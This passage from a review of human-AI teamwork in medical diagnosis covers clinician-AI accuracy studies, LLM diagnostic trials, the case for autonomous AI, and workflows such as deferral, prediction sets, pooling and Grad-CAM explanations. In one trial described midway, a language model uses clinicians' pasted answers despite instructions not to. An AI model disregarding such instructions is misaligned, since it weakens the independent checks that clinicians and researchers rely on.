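Campagner and colleagues apply the two conditions to the seven human-first studies whose acceptance and resistance rates appeared earlier. These accuracies are calculated from their counts:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 202 | 238 |
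| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy: bowel inflammation | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 954 | 251 |

Clinicians were more accurate with the AI than without it in all seven studies, but the pair was more accurate than the AI alone in only the last three. In those three, the AI was less accurate than the clinicians.

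Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four a "dominance trap". The AI is more accurate than the clinicians, they fail to recognize its errors, and the pair is less accurate than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues suggest that clinicians can become less willing to correct a strong AI because they come to rely on it too much.

The counts don't fit that explanation very well. In the four studies where the pair fell short of the AI, clinicians abandoned a right answer for wrong advice 169 times and rejected right advice 1,339 times. They overruled the AI often, but mostly when it was right. The AI's lead was also only three or four percentage points in two of the studies. A simpler explanation is that a more accurate AI is right in most disagreements, so a clinician who overrules it as readily as she would a weaker one will reject more right answers than wrong ones. A strong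 AI may well discourage clinicians from correcting it when they see its advice from the start, as the mammography experiment suggests, but the clinicians in these studies had all committed to an answer before seeing the advice.

The knee study also shows that making different errors is not enough. The radiologists and the AI were both wrong in only 83 of 1,548 decisions. A pair that always sided with whichever was right would therefore have scored 95%, but the actual score was 77%.

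Some of the improvement may have little to do with the AI's advice. In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians ended up with 70 more right answers than they started with. A net 37 of these came from cases where the AI agreed with the clinician's first answer but the clinician changed it anyway. Simply asking clinicians to look again might have produced the same gain in these cases.

Campagner and colleagues warn that their analysis is "not designed as a controlled experimental validation". The two conditions follow from counting and hold in any set of cases, so the seven studies could not have disproved them. The dominance trap is a claim about behaviour that could be wrong, but testing it would require randomly assigning similar clinicians a stronger or a weaker AI, which none of these studies did. In five of the seven, the researchers simulated the AI, including its mistakes.

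### The wider record

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found the same pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments, most of them outside medicine. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The pair did better than either alone where people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate.

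Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that the average loss came from prediction tasks, while tasks such as producing text or images showed gains. Diagnosis is closer to the prediction tasks.

These experiments used AI systems from before 2025. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates the work with a pipeline in which AI agents find new papers, extract the results and combine them, with very little human involvement. Its estimate is −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), so the pair still does worse than the better of the two alone. In both analyses, this comparison is slightly unfair to the pair because researchers identify the better of the two after seeing the results, and whichever came out ahead tends to have benefited from luck.

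*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* covers 52 clinical studies and similarly concludes that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity is rare. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the AI's output together with the case than when they gave their own answer first. This would make sense if the AI is usually more accurate and people are reluctant to change an answer they have committed to. Seeing the output with the case would be a disadvantage, though, wherever the AI is wrong.

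Strong and colleagues found that most of the 140 studies in their review reported benefits for human-AI teams. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because a team can do better than its clinicians but worse than its AI, as in the knee study, and studies of clinical AI use different definitions of an effective team.

### Clinicians working with language models

A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, made the shortfall well known among doctors. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with their usual resources, and half of the physicians could also use GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Graders scored both their reasoning and their diagnoses. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than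 the physicians without it.

The physicians gained almost nothing from access to a model that could have raised their scores a great deal. This may be partly because they overruled good advice, but access to a chatbot also doesn't guarantee receiving its diagnosis, since a physician has to decide what to ask and how much of the case to describe. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in studies like this had never used advanced generative AI, so some of the gap could close with practice.

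A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT designed for collaboration. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis that listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using conventional resources.

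These gains of 7 to 10 percentage points are much larger than the 2-point gain in the GPT-4 trial. The structured exchange may be the reason, although the AI systems and the cases also differed. The trial still gives no sign of complementarity, because the pair did not beat the AI, which scored 90% alone in the preprint and 87% in the published version, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. But the trial also doesn't show that the clinicians made the AI's answers worse, because the differences between the AI and the assisted clinicians were not statistically significant.

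Pooling the trials adds little. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies published up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed ones that qualified. In the two that measured accuracy, clinicians with a language model were right an estimated 1.59 times as often as clinicians without one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the true effect could be a large loss or a large gain. Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together showed a gain of 4.9 percentage points (0.65 to 9.12), but a new study's result would be expected to fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better.

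Wang and colleagues also found no overall time savings. Clinical notes got better, but factual error rates were about 26–36%. In studies that also tested the model alone, the pair did not always do better than the model.

There is at least one positive result. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined the diagnoses of clinicians and language models on written cases. According to UCSF's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx*, combining one clinician's diagnoses with one model's was more accurate than using either alone. Clinicians and language models must therefore sometimes make errors on different cases, which a suitable method of combining their answers can exploit.

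Written cases also leave out what happens to the patient. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in Kenya to use an electronic record with or without a language model's advice. Clinical officers are not doctors, but they provide much of the country's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures within 14 days.

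ReachMD reports that treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the AI and 2.0% without it, although documentation and treatment planning improved. NIHR Birmingham BRC, which supported the trial, describes the tool as safe and says it improved clinical decisions without significantly changing short-term outcomes. Failures were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. The trial also had no group treated by the AI alone, so it tests whether AI helps clinicians but can't show whether the pair does better than the AI by itself.

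### Should the AI decide alone?

If an AI alone is more accurate than either the clinician alone or the two together, a hospital that wants the fewest errors has a reason to leave the clinician out. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues made this case in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026). They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They also argue that having a physician correct the AI's errors is likely to make its performance worse.

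Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes evidence from three studies. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, though the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a 2023 randomized trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

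The insulin trial is the most persuasive of these because it involved real patients, but adjusting one drug towards a measurable target is an unusually well-defined task. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that physicians still match or beat AI in a few studies, including on cases with atypical features, and that language models can fail unpredictably. Two of the four have financial interests in AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

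They argue that physicians would make matters worse because experts distrust algorithms and overrule them too often, and because physicians' own skills may decline as they use AI. The seven clinical studies are consistent with the first reason. When the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, rejecting correct advice was a much more common mistake than accepting wrong advice. The evidence of declining skill is weaker, as the colonoscopy studies showed. Even without a decline in skill, an AI that keeps improving leaves fewer errors to correct, so physicians would have to become more selective about overruling it just to avoid lowering its score. The physician and commentator Vinay Prasad thinks it entirely possible that AI alone will make some medical decisions better than a doctor using AI.

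Adding a physician to an AI that is more accurate than she is can still raise accuracy, provided most of her overrides are right. Whether they are can differ between two tasks in the same hospital.

#### What the clinician knows

Clinicians are usually kept in the decision because they have information the AI lacks. Ackerson (2026), in *AI sees data. Clinicians see people*, recalls working as a physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit where, more than once, scans and scores showed no change in a patient but something seemed wrong to her. She acted on her instinct, and believes the outcome would have been worse if she had deferred to the data. Clinicians do notice things that nobody enters in a record. But complementarity depends on how often such instincts are right and how often they are wrong, and memorable successes can't show how often they were wrong.

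Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, offer a way to measure what she adds. They ask how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the AI's answers, and how much better with the clinician's answers as well:

value of her judgement = *R*(AI's answers and hers) − *R*(AI's answers only)

Here *R* is the highest average score anyone could achieve with that information. Suppose the AI labels 100 patients as having pneumonia and the physician disagrees about 20 of them. If 12 of those 20 have pneumonia, the best answer for all 20 is still "pneumonia", and her disagreement adds nothing to accuracy. If only 6 have it, reversing the AI's answer for the 20 gives 14 right answers instead of 6, a gain of 8 per 100 patients.

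A hospital could calculate this from its own records before deciding whether to remove the clinician. A value near zero would seriously weaken the argument from context, at least for that task. A high value would show only that her judgement contains useful information, since actual decisions may not use it as well as the ideal decision-maker would.

#### Rare failures

Counting right answers treats every error as equally bad, which is a poor assumption in medicine. In the simulated intensive care ward described earlier, doctors stopped most unsafe recommendations but also many safe ones. If one recommendation in 20 were unsafe, they would make six or seven needless stops for every justified one. The pair would then be right far less often than the AI alone. The doctors' review is still worthwhile if one unsafe dose does more harm than those needless stops, which seems likely when the unsafe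 dose could kill.

This is a better argument for a human check than the claim that the pair is more accurate, but it works only if clinicians catch the dangerous errors in particular. The simulation tested this only with gross errors and unhurried doctors.

#### Responsibility

The American Medical Association, the main professional body for US physicians, released a framework in August that keeps physicians central to care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026) that practicing medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test. He also doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department.

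Axios notes that who is liable for an AI's errors and how to pay for the care it provides are largely unresolved. In a discussion paper, the FDA considers evaluating generative AI devices much as physicians are evaluated. Until there are rules on these matters, keeping a physician in charge at least gives an injured patient someone to hold to account. But being in charge doesn't make the physician any better at spotting the AI's errors, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for errors she has no realistic chance of catching.

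Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, objects that most studies in which AI outperforms physicians measure steps such as diagnosis or following guidelines. Decades of work on healthcare quality have shown that better scores on such steps do not always mean healthier patients. He cites the Kenyan trial as an example. This is a good objection, but it applies equally to the claim that physicians with AI provide the best care. Settling the dispute for a given task would require a trial that assigns similar patients to a clinician, an AI, or both, and compares their health afterward.

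The choice can also differ between patients. An AI could decide the cases where clinicians' overrides are mostly wrong and mistakes do little harm, and pass the others to a human. This requires a deferral rule that identifies in advance which cases to pass on.

### Is complementarity too narrow a goal?

Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity should not be the standard for judging a human-AI team. It only means that the pair is more accurate than either member alone, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for good decisions. A clinician who is right 55% of the time and an AI that is right 60% of the time achieve complementarity if they reach 62% together, but no patient should want advice that is wrong so often. If an AI never made a mistake, complementarity would be impossible, but a clinician who always followed the AI would be perfectly reliable.

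Whether a pair counts as more accurate than either alone also depends on the benchmark. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) considers a stricter benchmark, which takes the better of the two answers in each case. In the 100-case example, this benchmark is 95. A clinician who always chooses correctly between her answer and the AI's can do no better than match it.

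Combining probabilities gives a pair slightly more room to beat the stricter benchmark. In the earlier discussion of exchanged predictions, two independent findings that each justified 80% justified 94% together. If the patient has the disease, 94% is closer to the truth than either original figure. Ferrario proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and the usual ways of scoring probabilities, a combined figure can beat the stricter benchmark only if it sometimes falls outside the range between the two originals, as 94% does here. An average never falls outside that range, so it can't beat the benchmark under these conditions. The benchmark is useful for measuring how much more accurate a pair could become, but it seems too strict for deciding whether to use a pair, since nobody knows beforehand which party will be right about a patient.

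Researchers can calculate complementarity only once they know the true outcomes, so a physician can't use it to decide whether to follow the AI on a current case. A result from last year may also no longer hold once the developer has updated the model. A pair that is more accurate overall than either member alone may still do worse for a small group of patients, such as those whose skin colour or age was rare in the training data.

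Checking the AI also takes time. If a clinician spends five minutes checking each case and this produces one more right answer in every 100 cases, each extra right answer takes more than eight hours of her time. That might be worthwhile in cancer screening but not in sorting routine referrals.

Ferrario and colleagues would treat a record of complementarity as one piece of evidence that a team's way of working is reliable, alongside tests on outside data, results for separate groups of patients, staff training, and monitoring after each update. They don't say how much weight each should have, so two hospitals could reach different decisions about the same AI from the same evidence.

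## Workflows for handling disagreement

A hospital that uses both a clinician and an AI to make a decision needs a procedure for when they disagree. It can control which of them answers first, send each case to only one of them, combine their lists of diagnoses, or bring in another clinician. These procedures need different information, and each can fail even when the clinician and the AI are both fairly accurate.

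### Who answers first

In a human-first workflow, the clinician's initial answer shows what she would have decided alone, but she may cling to it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared human-first and AI-first workflows in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, the trial of structured exchanges described earlier. The AI-first group scored 3 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The trial was designed to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

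In the human-first arm, the AI's answers were not independent of the clinicians'. Clinicians pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and the language model drew on them despite instructions not to. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. An AI that repeats the clinician's ideas is less likely to identify what she missed. Hospitals could avoid this by having the software analyse the case first and hide its answer until the clinician has entered hers.

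*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with PULSE, a language model. PULSE generates several lists of possible diagnoses, merges them into ten candidates, retrieves abstracts about each from the medical literature, and uses the abstracts to choose a main diagnosis and some alternatives. On 82 difficult endocrinology cases, its main diagnosis was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 34.6% for junior specialists working alone and 65.9% for a senior specialist.

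Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then saw PULSE's output and could revise their answers. They corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial errors. All five improved, finishing with 47.6–56.1% of the cases right, but none did as well as PULSE alone.

PULSE also misled them. Huang and colleagues describe switches from a right diagnosis to a wrong one as rare, but they show the rate only on a chart, and their other figures suggest these switches were not so rare. The highest correction rate, 47.2%, fits a specialist who began with 29 right answers and 53 wrong ones and corrected 25 of the errors. If that doctor had kept all 29 right answers, the final total would have been 54, but nobody in the group had more than 46. If these figures all refer to the main diagnosis, the doctor must have changed at least 8 right answers to wrong ones.

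Six other doctors (three junior specialists and three residents) saw PULSE's output from the start and got 45.1–62.2% of the cases right. Surprisingly, their results matched PULSE's less often than those of the doctors who had answered first. The doctor and PULSE were both right or both wrong in 63–88% of cases in this group, compared with 85–94% in the human-first group.

Huang and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's advice early helps doctors use it as one source of information among several, while seeing it late pulls them towards the AI's answer. That is possible, but the two groups contained different people, who were not randomly assigned. Less agreement with the AI is also not necessarily better. In the second group, some doctors were right where PULSE was wrong in up to 17% of cases, but some were wrong where it was right in up to 24%.

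An AI can also give advice while the clinician is still talking to the patient. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with an AI's help and 65% without it. After adjustment, the gain was 12.3 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). This supports giving advice early, but the study had no group that received the same advice after the consultation.

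### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions are interface features that interrupt quick acceptance of advice. Some require users to give their own answer before the advice appears. Others ask users to state how confident they are or to answer a question about the AI's suggestion.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested several of these on 108 people choosing meals for someone managing diabetes. Many participants rated themselves unfamiliar with diabetes care. Each participant answered 20 questions three times, first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with the suggestion plus one of six features.

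Participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. They were right 65% of the time alone and 68% after seeing it, while the AI was right 78% of the time. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 109 of 203 cases (54%). When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves in 200 of 481 cases (42%). These shares add up to about 96%, slightly below the 100% expected if they had switched at random. Answering first evidently did not enable them to tell good advice from bad.

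Chen and colleagues emphasise over-reliance on the AI. Participants abandoned 94 right answers when the AI was wrong, but they also kept 281 wrong answers that the AI's suggestion would have corrected. A feature that only made participants more sceptical of the AI could therefore have lowered their accuracy.

The six features were a written explanation, an image with the relevant areas highlighted, confidence figures for the AI and the participant, a prompt for participants to enter their own confidence and guess the AI's, reflective questions, and a chart of past performance. The confidence figures improved accuracy. The two features that required the most reflection, entering confidence and answering questions, produced no significant improvement. The result for explanations is hard to use because Chen and colleagues attribute better accuracy to the written explanation in some passages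 and to the highlighted image in others.

Average trust ratings fell in all six groups, but the fall was significant in only one. In the paper's text, this is the group that answered reflective questions, but in the results table the same figures belong to the group that saw the performance chart. Neither group had a significant gain in accuracy, so lower trust was not a sign of better decisions.

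With 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed useful effects. The extra feature always came last, so any gain might have come from considering the same question a third time. One participant reported having already decided by then. A prompt to reflect may work better before someone has settled on an answer, but this design cannot show whether it does.

### Sending each case to the AI or the clinician

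Deferral avoids some of these problems by letting only one party decide each case. The simplest rule passes a case to a clinician whenever the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. A learned rule also accounts for how well clinicians do on similar cases, because handing over an uncertain case is useful only if the clinician is likely to do better than the AI.

To build a learned rule, developers need past cases with the AI's score, a clinician's independent answer and the true diagnosis. Here is how 1,000 chest X-rays might look when sorted by the AI's pneumonia score:

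| AI's score | Patients | AI right | Clinician right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 600 | 588 | 570 | AI |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 250 | 165 | 210 | Clinician |
| Above 0.7 | 150 | 138 | 132 | AI |

The AI alone gets 891 right and the clinician alone gets 912. Following the last column gets 588 + 210 + 138 = 936 right, more than either alone, and the clinician reads only a quarter of the images. She doesn't have to judge when to trust the AI, because the rule already determines that.

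The total would still include 24 errors among the images that the AI handled alone. The AI was confident but wrong on these images, and no clinician would see them. The clinician got 210 of the 250 doubtful images right when they were mixed in with easier ones, but she might do better or worse on a list of only doubtful images.

*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) showed that a better estimate of the AI's uncertainty can save clinicians a lot of work. For fluid around the lungs, the paper's deferral rule referred 36% of patients to clinicians, compared with 69% for a rule without that estimate. Both rules had an F1 score of 0.96, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

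When an AI and a physician can defer to each other, it also matters who reads the case first. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared several rules for detecting signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, on chest X-rays. Accuracy was 86.9% when the AI read the image first and passed uncertain cases to a physician, but 82.4% when the roles were reversed. The AI alone scored 84.7% and physicians alone 80.8%. The confidence intervals overlapped, so this ranking is tentative. When the AI read first, it could decide up to 79% of cases.

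Google DeepMind (2023) introduced CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which learns when to use an existing diagnostic AI's answer and when to defer to clinicians. In UK breast screening, two people read each mammogram and another settles disagreements. On a large set of old UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than this procedure and missed cancers at the same rate. But Google DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical, and a test on old cases cannot show how radiologists would behave if they received only the cases CoDoC deferred to them.

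Later researchers have applied deferral to liver scarring. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the AI was better at detecting early scarring. Combining them with a decision rule reduced the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 74–92%. Deferral is well suited to cases like this, where the AI and the radiologist have clearly different strengths.

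The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI triage on more than 100,000 women attending breast screening. In the AI group, software sent mammograms with low risk scores to one radiologist and those with the highest scores to two. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to results published in 2025, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The AI group also needed about 44% fewer readings.

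This is much stronger evidence than a replay, but it supports a more cautious procedure than CoDoC. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not show that an AI can safely clear patients alone. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, which may explain part of the gain. The savings would not carry over directly to the United States, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026, *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*).

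*Safety guarantees and queues.* Some deferral methods have a mathematically proven limit on errors. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that learns from each human answer and keeps the overall error rate below a chosen level. On tasks outside medicine, it needed 25–81% fewer human judgements than the methods it was compared with. But the proof assumes that the human is always right, so in the X-ray example such a guarantee would not count any of the 40 cases, out of 250, that the clinician gets wrong.

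AI can also reorder the queue and leave every reading to a radiologist. This gets some patients treated sooner but delays others. For example, if each scan takes ten minutes to read and software that detects only bleeding in the brain moves four scans ahead of a patient with a torn aorta, that patient waits 40 minutes longer. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models such delays when a department uses several of these programs at once, and recommends counting patients whose conditions none of them detect. Its predictions rest on theory and simulation and still need to be checked in a hospital.

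### Prediction sets

A disagreement about the single most likely diagnosis may matter less if the clinician and the AI can agree on a short list to investigate. A prediction set is such a list with a coverage guarantee. With 90% coverage, the true diagnosis will be on the list for at least 90% of patients. This is an average across patients, so coverage can be much worse for those with a rare disease if it is better for everyone else. A list of every known disease would have perfect coverage, so a method also has to keep its lists short.

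*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* proposes a way to build the list jointly:

1. The clinician lists the diagnoses she considers plausible.
2. The AI gives each possible diagnosis a probability.
3. The software removes a diagnosis from her list if its probability falls below one threshold.
4. It adds a diagnosis she did not list if its probability is above another threshold.

The physician might list heart failure, pneumonia and asthma for the feverish patient. Suppose the AI gives pneumonia 55%, heart failure 25%, a blood clot in the lung 15% and asthma 1%. If the threshold is 2% for keeping a diagnosis and 10% for adding one, the software removes asthma and adds the clot. Heart failure stays on the list even though the AI gives pneumonia a higher probability.

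Developers set the thresholds using past patients whose diagnoses are known. They choose the first so that the software removes no more than a share ε of the true diagnoses that clinicians had listed, and the second so that it adds at least a share 1 − δ of those they had missed. If clinicians list the true diagnosis for a share *h* of patients, the joint list has coverage of at least

*h*(1 − ε) + (1 − *h*)(1 − δ)

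Suppose clinicians list the true diagnosis for 800 of 1,000 patients, ε is 5% and δ is 30%. The software removes the true diagnosis for at most 40 of the 800 and adds it for at least 140 of the other 200, so coverage rises from 80% to at least 90%.

The same settings could make an excellent clinician worse. If she already lists the true diagnosis for 970 patients, the software could remove it for about 48 of them and might add it for only 21 of the remaining 30. A smaller ε would remove fewer of her correct diagnoses but leave longer lists. A hospital needs to know how often its clinicians' lists include the true diagnosis before it chooses the settings. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* reports that, with suitable settings, joint sets had higher coverage, were smaller, or both, compared with sets from either party alone. The tests included written medical cases.

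The guarantee assumes that new patients and clinicians' lists resemble the past ones. Clinicians may undermine this assumption as they get used to the software. A physician who notices that the software usually adds blood clots might stop listing them, which would make her lists worse than those used to set the thresholds.

The paper therefore gives a second version that adjusts the thresholds after each outcome. With ε at 5%, wrongly removing a true diagnosis loosens the threshold for keeping diagnoses 19 times as much as correctly keeping one tightens it. The adjustments balance when the software removes one in 20 of the true diagnoses the clinician listed. This version doesn't require future patients to resemble past ones, but the hospital must learn the true diagnosis each time.

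### Pooling several clinicians and models

Statistical pooling combines answers by a fixed formula, so nobody has to persuade anyone else. Zöller and colleagues, whose hybrid groups outperformed physicians or language models alone, used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians on an online platform. They also collected lists from five language models. Their method has four steps:

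1. Each physician and model lists possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, without seeing the AI's or anyone else's list.
2. Software translates the diagnoses into standard medical codes, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same answer.
3. Each diagnosis scores the weight of its source divided by its rank on that source's list.
4. The software adds up the scores and ranks the diagnoses again.

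The weights were based on accuracy on a separate group of cases. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared a single weight because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

Suppose a physician's ranking has a weight of 1 and a model's has a weight of 1.2, and each diagnosis earns the weight divided by its rank in each list. The physician ranks heart failure first and pneumonia second, while the model ranks pneumonia first, a blood clot second and heart failure third. Heart failure scores 1 + 1.2/3 = 1.4 and pneumonia scores 1/2 + 1.2 = 1.7, so pneumonia comes first. If a second physician, also with a weight of 1, lists only heart failure, its score rises to 2.4 and it moves ahead of pneumonia.

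Pooling worked because physicians and models often missed different diagnoses. The best model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five in about 34% of cases, and individual physicians left it off theirs in 49%. Zöller and colleagues report that when a model missed the diagnosis, a physician listed it 30–38% of the time, depending on the model. Based on these figures, the best model and one physician would both miss it in about 24% of cases. Even the weakest model, which did worse than the average physician, generally improved the pooled answer slightly.

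Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians also helped more than adding another physician, which is useful where specialists are scarce. But the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and newer ones may make fewer of the errors that physicians corrected. A hospital would also need to recalculate the weights after each model update.

The method needs comparable lists from everyone and a set of solved cases. It fails when most of the group makes the same mistake, because each repetition adds to the wrong diagnosis's score. Several models trained on similar text could outvote a physician who had noticed something unusual. A hospital would also have to decide how its physicians should use the result. If a physician can overrule the pooled list, she still has to decide whether to follow it, as with any other AI advice, although the list already includes her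 own opinion.

### Asking another clinician

If the clinician and the AI disagree, a hospital can ask a second clinician to review the case. This costs less than getting two human opinions on every patient, but it works only if the disagreements occur in cases where the first clinician is likely to be wrong.

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* gives some evidence that it does. Medical experts and ConfiDx, a language model adapted for diagnosis, assessed 200 hospital cases:

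| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ConfiDx agreed | 148 | 10 |
| ConfiDx disagreed | 14 | 28 |

The experts were wrong in 28 of the 42 disagreements and 10 of the 158 agreements. A second expert who reviewed only the disagreements would have seen 21% of the cases and 74% of the experts' errors.

ConfiDx was less accurate than the experts when it worked alone, and its advice did not substantially improve their diagnoses. It may still be useful for flagging difficult cases, because an AI can do this even when its diagnosis is wrong. But ConfiDx may have had access to the experts' answers when it made its predictions. If so, a fully independent AI could disagree with experts more often, and the expert might be wrong in a smaller share of those disagreements.

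A review can also replace right answers with wrong ones. The experts were right in 14 of the 42 disputed cases, so a second expert with the final say would have to be right in more than 14 to improve the total. That may be harder than it sounds, because trained experts had already got two-thirds of these cases wrong. Ideally, the reviewer should give an opinion before seeing the AI's answer or the first clinician's, because otherwise both reviewer and clinician may defer to the AI. Reviewing only disagreements would also miss the 10 cases where ConfiDx agreed with an expert who was wrong.

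### Choosing a workflow

A hospital can narrow the choice with two pieces of information: how accurate the clinician and the AI are separately, and how often they make the same errors. In the earlier 100-case example, both were right in 65 cases and they disagreed about 30. If they review the disagreements together and settle a share *q* of them correctly, then

number right = 65 + 30*q*

Always following the AI would give a score of 85, so joint review is worthwhile only if it settles more than two thirds of the disagreements correctly. After the update that raised the AI's score to 95, the AI was right in 23 of 26 disagreements, so joint review would have to settle more than 88% of them correctly. The hospital would then do better to follow the AI by default and reserve human checks for errors that could cause serious harm.

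If the clinician is more accurate than the AI, her answer is the better default, and she can treat the AI's disagreement as a reason to look again. Joint review is most promising when both are about equally accurate but make different errors. If they mostly make errors on the same patients, there are few disagreements to review, and another test would probably help more than further discussion.

None of the studies above assigned patients to a workflow chosen using these rules. The PULSE results show how the choice could depend on who is on duty. On its own, PULSE was right 57% of the time, more often than the junior specialists were even after revising their answers with its help. The senior specialist was right 66% of the time, which would favour keeping the senior's answer and using PULSE as a prompt to reconsider. But with only 82 cases, the 9-point difference between PULSE and the senior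 specialist could be due to chance.

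## What explanations show and why they might guide trust

When a clinician disagrees with an AI, she needs a way to tell whether the AI is right. Developers add explanations partly to help her do this. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* describes explanations as simplified representations of how a model's inputs affect its predictions. Different kinds of explanation leave out different things.

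### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that raised a classifier's score. One widely used method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017 for neural networks that process images in layers. By the later layers, the network has turned the image into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each grid has high values wherever some pattern that the network has learned appears. For the X-ray that scored 0.83 for pneumonia, Grad-CAM works as follows:

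1. It runs the X-ray through the network and keeps the last set of feature maps, perhaps 512 grids of 7 × 7 cells.
2. For every cell in every grid, it calculates how fast the pneumonia score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages these rates over each grid, and the average becomes the grid's weight.
4. At each position, it multiplies each grid's value by that grid's weight and adds up the results.
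5. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and displays it in colour.

In an example with only two grids, the weights are 0.5 and −0.3. Where the grids' values are 4 and 2, the total is 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, so that part of the X-ray lights up. Where their values are 1 and 3, the total is −0.4 and the area stays dark.

The map shows roughly which parts of the image supported the network's answer, but not which features in those parts mattered. The physician with the feverish patient already knows there is a shadow in the lung and thinks it comes from heart failure. A bright patch over that shadow gives her no reason to prefer pneumonia. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist who has a heat map and an 87% probability of cancer but no answer when the patient asks why. Grad-CAM also leaves out evidence against the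 diagnosis, because its last step discards negative totals.

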